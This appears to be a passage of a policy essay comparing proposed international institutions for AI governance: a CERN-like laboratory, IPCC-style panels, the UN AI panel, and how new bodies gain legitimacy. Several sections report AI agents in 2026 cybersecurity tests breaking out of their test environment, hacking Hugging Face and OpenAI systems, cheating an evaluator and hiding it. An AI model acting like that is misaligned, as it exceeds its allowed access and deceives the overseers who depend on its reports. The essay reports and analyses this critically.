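The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that has campaigned hardest for a European laboratory, wants something more centralised than the EU's gigafactories. Its *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any single European government or company, and proposes an institution that would build Europe's own models and make trustworthy AI its main research problem. The gigafactories would provide computing power to many separate users, which puts them closer to the proposal for shared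 access. The main purpose of the EU's plans is to make Europe more competitive, and none of them includes a ban on research elsewhere. A European laboratory could still reduce catastrophic risk if it found better safety methods and American and Chinese developers adopted them.

### Openness and secrecy

CERN publishes its work, but a laboratory that studies dangerous models cannot publish everything. Hausenloy and colleagues note that their proposed consortium might look for ways to get the same ability out of a smaller, more predictable model. If the method got out, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

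A safety laboratory could manage this by publishing its tests and safety methods, which it would want developers to copy, and dividing sensitive information so that few people see all of it. Ho and colleagues suggest internal reviews that would protect secrets while exposing the research to scientific criticism.

The exclusive laboratory would find it harder to reassure governments than CERN does, because any government can read CERN's results and see that it is not designing weapons. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the ban but only a few people to take part in the most advanced research. Most member countries would therefore have to trust that a secret laboratory had no military projects. They might accept inspections by people with security clearance in place of open results, but the laboratory would then need a second institution to monitor it.

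Secrecy might also fail. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose hidden from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They do not mention Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design in 1945. The Soviets still had to make plutonium before they could build a bomb, whereas somebody who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

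### One laboratory with a monopoly

A laboratory that alone had the most capable AI would be worth seizing. The host government could take it over, or a group of members could use its models against the rest, and nobody else would have a system strong enough to resist. Its errors would also be harder to correct, because if its researchers wrongly judged a model safe, no other team could legally build a similar one to check.

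Defenders can reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies that most governments do not control. *Taking control* says that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of the most dangerous systems. That claim is too strong if the consortium copies CERN's Council, which gives each government one vote, because people whose government ignores them would still have no say. Delegates would also struggle to oversee research that most of them were not allowed to see. And competition limits what any of today's companies can do with a temporary lead, while a monopoly would not face that limit.

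Hausenloy and colleagues propose fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as a partial remedy for the single point of failure. If one group made a mistake, another might notice. They concede that this would make security and control harder. For example, if each laboratory independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, ten would have a 9.6% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The right number of laboratories depends on whether theft or scientific error is the greater danger, and nobody has good estimates of either.

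A network does little to prevent seizure. The founders could choose a neutral host such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues mention because it has good relations with both the United States and China, but Singapore could not defend the site against either of them. It might be safer to require several governments to approve each large training run and to keep part of the necessary hardware in different countries. No one has tried such an arrangement for AI, and it would have to work even when a member wanted to break it. Until someone shows that it can, concentration of power is the best reason to reject the exclusive laboratory, even for people who would welcome the ban.

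### Whether the laboratory would speed up dangerous AI

Bringing the best researchers together with enormous computing power is also a good way to make AI more capable. Safety research is not always separate from work on capabilities, as the example of the smaller model shows. A safety laboratory that published a better way to make models reliable would help companies sell them for more demanding work, and might increase investment in the next generation of models.

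The usual reply is that the laboratory would control its own pace, starting with existing capabilities and going further only after proving that its models were safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they propose, so the consortium might have to stay at existing capabilities for years. The plan offers members medical discoveries at first and, later, a share in the wealth from general-purpose systems. With every year that passed without results, members would have more reason to lower the standard of proof, and the laboratory's own staff would be under the same pressure. A separate body with no stake in the benefits would have to judge the proof.

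This objection applies more strongly to a European laboratory like the one the Centre for Future Generations proposes, because building competitive models is part of its purpose, which would add a developer to the race. Supporters would have to argue that its models would be safer than those customers would otherwise use, or that its safety research would spread faster than its advances in capability.

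The exclusive laboratory is the least exposed while the ban holds. If the ban broke down, its members would have years of secret research and a strong incentive to take it home and continue alone.

### Who would run it

Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that the UN has little advantage in running a research centre like CERN. AI expertise and computing power are concentrated in a few countries and companies, so a group of like-minded, technologically advanced countries might do better. Companies and research institutions could also form government-funded consortia. Nabil wants the UN to concentrate on technical standards and ethics, where it has more experience.

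Advocates of a joint laboratory can mostly agree. CERN is not a UN agency, though UNESCO helped to create it and its treaty requires the two to cooperate. A safety laboratory could begin with the countries and companies that wanted one, as Ho and colleagues propose. This approach would not work for an exclusive laboratory, which depends on a ban on similar work elsewhere. A group of like-minded countries would almost certainly leave out either the United States or China, and a ban that did not bind both would not stop the race.

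CERN's history is not much help with that problem, because its founders were all European and included neither Cold War superpower. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a closer precedent because the United States, China and Russia all take part. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 the organisation postponed the start of research operations to 2034. ITER shows that rivals can share a laboratory when the commercial and military rewards are decades away, but frontier AI already earns billions of dollars a quarter and armies already use it.

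## A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC

A scientific panel requires far less from governments than a joint laboratory does, because its members only assess existing research. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies founded in 1988. The IPCC runs no experiments and cannot limit emissions. Every few years it publishes a long assessment of what scientists know about the climate, with a short summary that governments have approved.

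### How the IPCC writes an assessment

Each report goes through five stages:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The IPCC does not pay the authors.
3. The authors write a first draft, which other experts review. Experts and governments then review a second draft.
4. The authors revise the chapters and draft a summary for policymakers, and governments comment on the summary.
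5. Government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to any sentence.

The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 review comments. The whole process takes five to seven years and involves approval by 195 governments, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024).

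Governments cannot easily dismiss findings they have approved. The European Court of Human Rights relied heavily on IPCC reports when it decided the Swiss climate case, and none of the governments involved disputed them. Approval also helps officials write the findings into national policy.

Having governments edit the summary line by line takes time and sometimes weakens the text. The draft of a 2014 summary on cutting emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, and delegates removed them. The charts stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit line by line. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so a government can delete an awkward finding from the summary more easily than it can insert a false one. Pouget and colleagues mention a broader complaint, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political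 compromise.

A cycle of several years would be too slow for AI. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the systems could complete tasks 380 to 33,000 times as long. The trend may well not last that long, but even one year of it would make the tasks three to eight times as long, so an annual report would also soon be out of date.

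### One report or two

Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single organisation could produce a report that was fast, rigorous, broad and acceptable to every government. A report on the dangers of advanced AI alone can come out quickly, but many governments worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader report would interest them but take longer to agree on. A report that cites only peer-reviewed papers misses the newest work. Policymakers who help write a text are more likely to accept it, but they slow it down and may soften it.

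The paper therefore recommends two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists working under another organisation would write a narrow one on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would have little say beyond endorsing the questions. The UN could formally request the narrow report as evidence for its own, which would give the UN technical depth and the scientists political influence.

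For the narrow report, Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts. The network of national AI institutes was likely to know the models best, but its members were few and mostly from rich countries. The OECD had long experience of producing annual technical reports, but China was not a member. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations, was more inclusive but depended on project funding. Using any of the three would have meant giving a new task to a body that already existed or was forming, so premise 5 looks doubtful, at least for scientific assessment.

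### The International AI Safety Report

The narrow report already existed in an early form. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and Yoshua Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

The International AI Safety Report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. The interim version dealt with what these systems can do, the main kinds of harm, and how well researchers can test the systems and reduce the dangers. It left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Ireland's representative wrote a short dissent, finding the general tone too negative.

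More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. At a session on the report that month, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous AI agents as a notable change since 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Five months later, the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face.

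By the Carnegie paper's standards, the report works well as a fast, narrow assessment. It has come out roughly once a year, with two shorter updates in late 2025, and one person can settle disputes over the text. It is less inclusive, since most of the world's governments have no representative among its advisers. It also has no permanent international body to host it. AISI provides the secretariat, and British ministers have already shown that they can suddenly change that institute's priorities.

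### The UN's panel

The UN's panel follows neither half of the Carnegie recommendation. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from the same country or employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

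The members summarise existing research in an annual report, which they present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of up to two days a year. They can also issue thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. The panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments choose its members, but its findings do not need UN approval.

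| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| What governments do | Agree the outline, nominate authors, review drafts, approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Nominate candidates and appoint the members |
| Who has the last word on the text | Governments and authors together, for the summary | The chair | The members |
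| Usual interval | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

The closest precedent for a scientist-led UN panel on AI is the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, whose scientists write reports that do not need government approval. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee, whereas AI changes quickly and has large economic and military stakes. They feared that a scientist-led UN process would weaken the reports' content on risk and also lose the acceptance that comes from involving governments.

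The fear about acceptance was partly justified. The United States demanded a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the first day of their term. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel still includes two Americans, two Chinese members and a Russian whose appointment Ukraine criticised. Their presence gives the findings some credibility in those countries but does not commit any government to accept them.

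The fear about dilution also had some basis. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, less than five months after the term began. The report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk may lead to catastrophic outcomes. But it also covers health, farming, schools, jobs, child safety, elections and the thousands of languages that AI serves badly, so only a small share of the text is about catastrophe.

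The panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel interprets this as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. It can therefore examine whether a model would help a terrorist start a pandemic, but not whether it would help an army's weapons programme. It lists the extent of the terrorist danger among the questions science cannot yet answer. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention leave a similar gap for military uses, and creating a new body did not avoid it.

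### The brief on AI agents

The hack of Hugging Face grew out of cybersecurity training and tests that OpenAI ran between May and July 2026. The AI agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, and they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees did not know about the hack for several days.

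The panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released on 21 September, about two months after the news broke. It distinguished what had happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of later ones, but it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviewed practices that other high-risk industries already use, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but made no recommendations.

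In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The release described the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". It is unlikely that 195 governments would approve that word, or approve any text within two months.

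The brief came out at a good time, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly and two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that, on the day of the release, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in a joint declaration that people must keep control of AI. The countries must have negotiated most of the declaration beforehand, so the brief probably had little effect on its wording. But the panel did provide one account of the incident that every delegation could read before the debate. A delegation with no AI experts at home would otherwise have had to rely on the companies or the press.

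Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They objected to language that attributes motives to software, including a passage on agents that "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They also thought that corporate liability already gave governments enough reason to act, without relying on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

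There is good evidence for part of this. OpenAI's own report acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. In its press release, the panel also called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But even when a company is careless, its agents' behaviour may still need explaining, because a more careful developer would want to know whether its own agents might try the same thing.

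Liability is also a weaker substitute than Tucker and colleagues suggest. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but only up to the amount it could pay. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion judgment has no further financial reason to avoid a disaster that costs a hundred times as much. The panel raised this problem, along with the difficulty of proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

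The dispute does expose a weakness in the panel's procedure. In the IPCC, governments agree on the outline and outside experts comment on two drafts, so critics of the framing can object before publication. The UN panel chose its own subject and published quickly. At the appointment vote, Britain's delegate had urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel released the brief as an advance version that it may update, so outside experts could still review it briefly without delaying the first warning.

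### Evidence that companies hold

Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but AI researchers often need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model or find out what an agent did inside a company's network. The *Preliminary Report* acknowledges that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

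Even Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, could not get the agents' full records from OpenAI, which had not agreed to its request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. METR's investigation makes the brief more than a summary of company statements, but METR also needs a developer's consent for access, so the panel's best independent source still depends on company cooperation.

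A panel on the IPCC's model would have even less information, because peer-reviewed papers reach it later than company reports do. Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national AI institutes, to collect sensitive data from companies and remove confidential details before passing the rest to scientists. Reporting requirements, combined with legal protection for companies that comply, could encourage accurate disclosure. Governments would have to make these rules, because the General Assembly's resolution asks the panel to synthesise existing research and gives it no power to demand any.

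This is a serious objection to relying on a panel alone, but it gives little reason to found a different one, because a separate body on catastrophic risk would face the same limits on access. An international institution could be more useful for pooling incident reports, since the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. If national authorities received compulsory reports and pooled them, scientists could compare, say, 40 escapes instead of studying one in detail. The database would need common definitions and a host, but the panel's secretariat could host it, as could the OECD, which already keeps a database of AI incidents.

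### What a panel without powers can change

At the launch of the *Preliminary Report*, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know." UN News (2026) reported that he left the next step to them. The climate record suggests they may not take it. Accepted findings made climate agreements easier to reach but did not make countries cut emissions quickly. Governments signed the UN's climate convention in 1992, two years after the first IPCC assessment, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

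A scientific panel's findings can still acquire legal force that the panel could not give them, as the Swiss climate case showed. The IPCC had only estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit before reaching different levels of warming, and governments had chosen which level to set as the limit. Similarly, AI scientists could estimate how often a given safeguard fails as agents become more capable, and governments could decide what failure rate to tolerate, which would give courts and regulators a standard to apply.

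The panel describes methods of testing AI as critically underdeveloped. Until these methods improve, a panel can warn of risks, correct false claims and show where evidence is missing. Another body has to inspect data centres or stop releases. Defenders of purpose-built institutions can fairly point out that the panel does not fill this need.

Government approval would make action more likely only if the right governments gave it. If approval had required consensus, the United States could have blocked the September brief. The brief needed no approval, so every other government can read it even if the United States ignores it. Line-by-line approval makes more sense for slow-moving questions, such as AI's effects on employment, where a year's delay does less harm and officials need a shared basis for policy. Pouget and colleagues had this division of labour in mind, and the UN could still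 adopt it by asking governments to approve a periodic summary and leaving the briefs to the scientists.

### Whether catastrophe needs a panel of its own

The UN panel counts in favour of founding new bodies for AI, because the General Assembly could have asked the International Telecommunication Union or UNESCO to do the work, but instead created a panel and used their staff to support it. But the panel does not show that catastrophic risks need a separate body. Its remit ranges from crop forecasts to rogue agents, yet it produced a focused assessment of loss of control little more than seven months after the Assembly appointed its members.

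The panel's breadth probably helped it politically. At the appointment vote, the delegate speaking for the main group of developing countries and China welcomed AI governance that would include them fairly, and China asked the panel to treat building up countries' capacity as a core issue. A panel restricted to catastrophe would have offered these governments much less. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can accumulate into a collapse, breadth is also useful scientifically, because the same members examine disinformation, surveillance and loss of control and can look for ways one worsens another.

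The case for separation rests on the depth required, since a yearly technical review of everything that could go badly wrong is much harder to write than a brief about one well-documented incident. For that kind of detail, the UN panel relies on the International AI Safety Report. Its *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The two projects complement each other roughly as Pouget and colleagues hoped, though without a formal agreement. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which makes coordination easy but also means that the two projects' conclusions are not fully independent when they agree.

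This supports keeping a separate report on advanced AI, with secure funding and backing from a wider group of governments. A report needs scientists and a small secretariat, and an existing organisation can supply both. The UN panel could do part of this work itself, because the resolution already allows it to set up working groups, including a permanent one on catastrophic risk. Only the General Assembly can lift the ban on military subjects, and it may reconsider the panel's terms at its review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

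## Whether a new institution can inherit legitimacy

A working group inside the UN panel would carry the UN's name from the start. A separate body for catastrophic risk would need another source of legitimacy. Rights institutions have built theirs over decades. The European Court of Human Rights gave its first judgment in 1960, and governments that lose a case there usually pay the compensation, even if they complain about the ruling.

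People who distrust purpose-built institutions object that a new one would lack legitimacy. The staff of a new AI agency would mostly be technical specialists, many of them from the companies they inspected, and they could not publish much of their evidence. If the agency told a developer to stop a training run, the developer's government could reasonably ask who gave a few hundred engineers that right. Defenders reply that the agency could inherit legitimacy from an institution that already has it.

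### What makes a global institution legitimate

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, proposes a standard for judging claims to legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning the right to rule. In their account, ruling includes making rules and trying to secure compliance through penalties or benefits. An agency that can stop a training run clearly rules by this definition, so it has much more to justify than a scientific panel, which hardly rules at all.

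Buchanan and Keohane rejected two simpler standards. The consent of states is not enough, because some governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little real choice about signing. Full democracy asks too much, because the world has no common electorate and every existing global institution would fail. Their own standard has five parts:

- consent: democratic states continue to accept the institution
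- minimal moral acceptability: it does not persistently violate basic human rights
- comparative benefit: it does better than the feasible alternatives
- integrity: its conduct matches its own procedures and stated goals
- openness to challenge: outsiders can get enough information to judge it and press for changes

Comparative benefit connects legitimacy to premise 6, the claim that a purpose-built institution would do better. If an existing body could do the job as well at little extra cost, a new one would have less reason to exist and a weaker claim to obedience.

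Openness is the hardest part for an AI agency, because it cannot publish the details of a pathogen test. It could let outsiders with security clearance check the evidence. It could also tell the public what it was withholding and why, similar to what METR did when it listed the evidence about Anthropic that it could not discuss.

### Three routes of inheritance

An older body can found the new one. The new body can also adopt norms that governments have already accepted elsewhere, or share members or overseers with an older body, so that people who are already accountable to someone are responsible for it too.

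Each route helps with a different part of the standard for legitimacy. Being founded by an existing institution helps with consent, because that institution's member states have usually had a say in creating the new body. Borrowed human rights norms help with moral acceptability if somebody enforces them. Shared oversight helps with integrity and openness. None of the three can supply comparative benefit, which the new body has to demonstrate through its own work.

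Founding does little without the other two, as the history of a UN Security Council sanctions committee shows. The Council had about as strong a legal claim as any international body could have when it set up the committee in 1999. UN members had to freeze the assets of anyone the committee listed as a suspected supporter of al-Qaida. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the list, had no chance to see or answer the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down, as it applied to Kadi, the EU regulation that froze his money. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

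An AI agency that stopped a company's training run on secret evidence could expect a similar challenge. Its founders would do better to include a right of appeal from the start than to rely on the reputation of the charter's signatories.

### How the originals got their standing

CERN came out of a UNESCO process. At UNESCO's general conference in Florence in June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution authorising UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, took up the idea, and UNESCO convened the meetings at which European governments agreed on a plan. UNESCO's involvement gave physicists a way to reach ministers, and gave governments a neutral place to meet five years after the war. But UNESCO neither runs nor funds CERN, and CERN's reputation now depends on its physics and probably no longer on UNESCO's role in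 founding it.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. The two agencies already sponsored a small advisory group of scientists on greenhouse gases when the United States pressed for a panel in which governments would have a larger role.

The parent agencies' backing did not win everyone's trust. In 1990, after the first assessment, the General Assembly put the climate treaty negotiations under its own authority. Many developing countries preferred this to a process run by the two agencies and the panel, in which they had played a smaller part.

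The IPCC later needed outside help to repair its standing. Its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error became public, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The IPCC then changed how it handled errors and adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC's link to the UN was useful here because it brought scrutiny, more than twenty years after the panel was founded.

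The IAEA is the most relevant precedent, since neither CERN nor the IPCC makes rules for outsiders. The IAEA's origins are only loosely tied to the UN. Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly, but a small group of states led by the United States drafted the statute. The group grew to 12 and took in the Soviet Union and India. In October 1956, 81 countries approved the statute at a conference at UN headquarters. The IAEA is legally separate from the UN and has its own treaty.

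The International Atomic Energy Agency draws some of its legitimacy from the UN. Its statute commits it to the UN's purposes and principles, and it reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when necessary. But the direct agreement of 81 governments, including both superpowers, probably did more for its authority. An AI agency could copy the statute and the reporting lines in a few weeks, but it would be much harder to get a similar agreement.

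### What offspring take from their parents

*Organizational Progeny* (Johnson, 2014) uses data on nearly 200 intergovernmental organisations to study how existing organisations shape new ones. According to Busby's (2015) review of the book, *Are states losing control to IOs?*, most new organisations are offspring of existing ones. The parents try to shape the new organisations to their own advantage and to insulate them from governments' influence over voting, funding and oversight.

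*The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a post by the book's author on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, summarises the results. Organisations with such parents are less likely than those created by states alone to give governments vetoes and other formal controls. The examples include the UN Development Programme and the IPCC. The IPCC is an awkward example because governments approve its summaries line by line. A body can therefore be insulated from governments in some respects and tightly controlled by them in others.

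An AI agency's inspectors need protection from a government that wants a bad result kept quiet. But the more protection they have, the fewer ways democratic states have to withdraw their consent, and the less their continuing consent means. A reasonable compromise would let member states set the agency's budget and review its work every few years, without letting any of them block a particular inspection or finding.

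A new institution can also inherit defects from the institutions it depends on. The IAEA relies on the Security Council for enforcement, so the permanent members' veto limits the IAEA even though no country has a veto on the agency's own board.

A founding mistake can also last a long time. The IAEA's statute reserves seats on the board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced in each region. Apartheid South Africa held Africa's seat until 1977. In *An Abdication of Global Governance?*, Johnson argues that the failings of international institutions often go back to their design, because institutions change slowly and rarely shut down. An AI agency might well reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced developers. Its founders should then also decide how a country can lose its seat.

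This research shows that parent institutions pass rules and structures to their offspring, but none of it measures legitimacy or shows that they pass on trust too.

*The social legitimacy of international organisations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2015) used surveys from many countries to study confidence in the UN. People who trusted their own country's political institutions tended to trust the UN as well. The UN's performance also mattered, but the study found little evidence that representation did.

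This correlation may be only partly due to legitimacy spilling over from one institution to another. *Why national and international legitimacy beliefs are linked* (2020), a later paper by the same two researchers, found that people who generally trust others are more likely to trust both kinds of institution. Some of the correlation would then reflect the respondents themselves and would not carry over to a new agency. These studies also compare national institutions with international ones that already exist, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a new institution inherits legitimacy from the one that creates it.

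Spillovers can also run upwards, from participating companies to the institution. Haack, Pfarrer and Scherer (2014), in *Legitimacy-as-Feeling*, argue that most people know little about complicated international schemes and judge them partly by how they feel about the best-known companies that take part. A scandal at one AI company could therefore damage the legitimacy of an agency it helped found.

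Sociological legitimacy also depends on the audience. A government in West Africa may trust an AI agency more because the UN founded it, while the White House may trust it less for the same reason. The agency's founders may not find a parent institution that satisfies everyone.

### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, is a joint appeal from 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds.

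The sentence is vague enough to attract people who disagree about premise 5. Those who want to extend existing bodies can stress the first half, and those who want a new agency can stress the second. The call also doesn't specify who would found the institution. "UN member states" could act through the General Assembly or write a separate treaty, as they did for the IAEA.

The call's standing so far comes mainly from its signatories, who include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Most represent democracies, which counts in its favour under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, though the leaders of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed. No Latin American leader has signed, nor have the leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan, though the call remains open to others.

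The text never mentions human rights. It requires AI to comply with international law, which includes human rights law, and includes a request that governments not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. An institution built from this text alone would have a clear security task but no explicit duty to protect human rights while carrying it out. A charter could easily add that duty, but only if somebody raised the issue.

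### The Security Council meeting

Two days later the Security Council held the meeting on frontier AI that France had convened. The United States and China took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Michael Kratsios warned against a drift towards global governance, continuing an older American policy. A year earlier he had said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

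China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to strengthen cooperation and give weight to both development and security, according to China Radio International's Korean service (2026). In late July, according to China Daily (2026), Fu described the UN as a broad platform on which China would consult other countries about the future of AI governance. In November Fu told the Council that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Fu also warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. Xinhua's report of the speech includes no offer to let inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

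China is more willing than the United States to accept the UN as the parent body of a new institution, but supporting the UN's role requires little of China until somebody proposes verification.

The companies gave the Council more detail than the two governments did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.
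- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that affect global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, wanted companies to have to share complete records of what their agents do. Delangue also promoted open-source AI as a way to avoid concentrating power in a few companies and countries.

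Yoshua Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. According to Xinhua, none of the four asked for a new agency, although Altman had called for something like an IAEA in 2023. An existing body or a network could handle most of what they wanted. The main exception is Amodei's verification system, because two rivals would have to trust whoever did the verifying.

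Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council, "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and said that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. The principle is sensible, but Altman's support does not make any particular institution legitimate. A company can gain public credit by asking for oversight that it does not expect governments to agree on.

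The UN Security Council could create an AI body, as it set up a commission in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Such a body would start with more legal authority than any other, because the Council's decisions can bind every UN member. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the American position makes a veto likely. The General Assembly has no veto, so it could create the scientific panel over American objections, but it cannot order a country to open a data centre to inspectors.

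### The Paris Declaration

With the Paris Declaration, France tried a smaller group and let companies sign. Nine states and nine companies signed it on 9 November. The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

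The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for methods and results that are safe to publish. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration has no penalties for breaking these promises.

The declaration is more cautious about institutions than the September call, which it cites among the efforts it follows. It commits signatories to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help and what it might cover. For evaluation, it points to an existing network of national institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A body that grew out of this process would get its legitimacy from shared membership, because it would be run by officials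 and evaluators who already answer to their own governments.

The companies' signatures are useful because the companies control the evidence, but they also blur who is overseeing whom. A developer that helps write the framework, carries out the tests and signs alongside governments has much more influence over its overseers than an airline has over the authority that certifies its planes. The declaration leaves the final say to national authorities and asks for independent evaluation, so the signatories saw this problem. Any institution that followed would be easier to trust if companies could advise it but not vote.

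According to Xinhua, Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. If he is right, an AI agency will earn more trust from one well-handled enforcement case than from a long list of founders.

### China's organisation and the November vote

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

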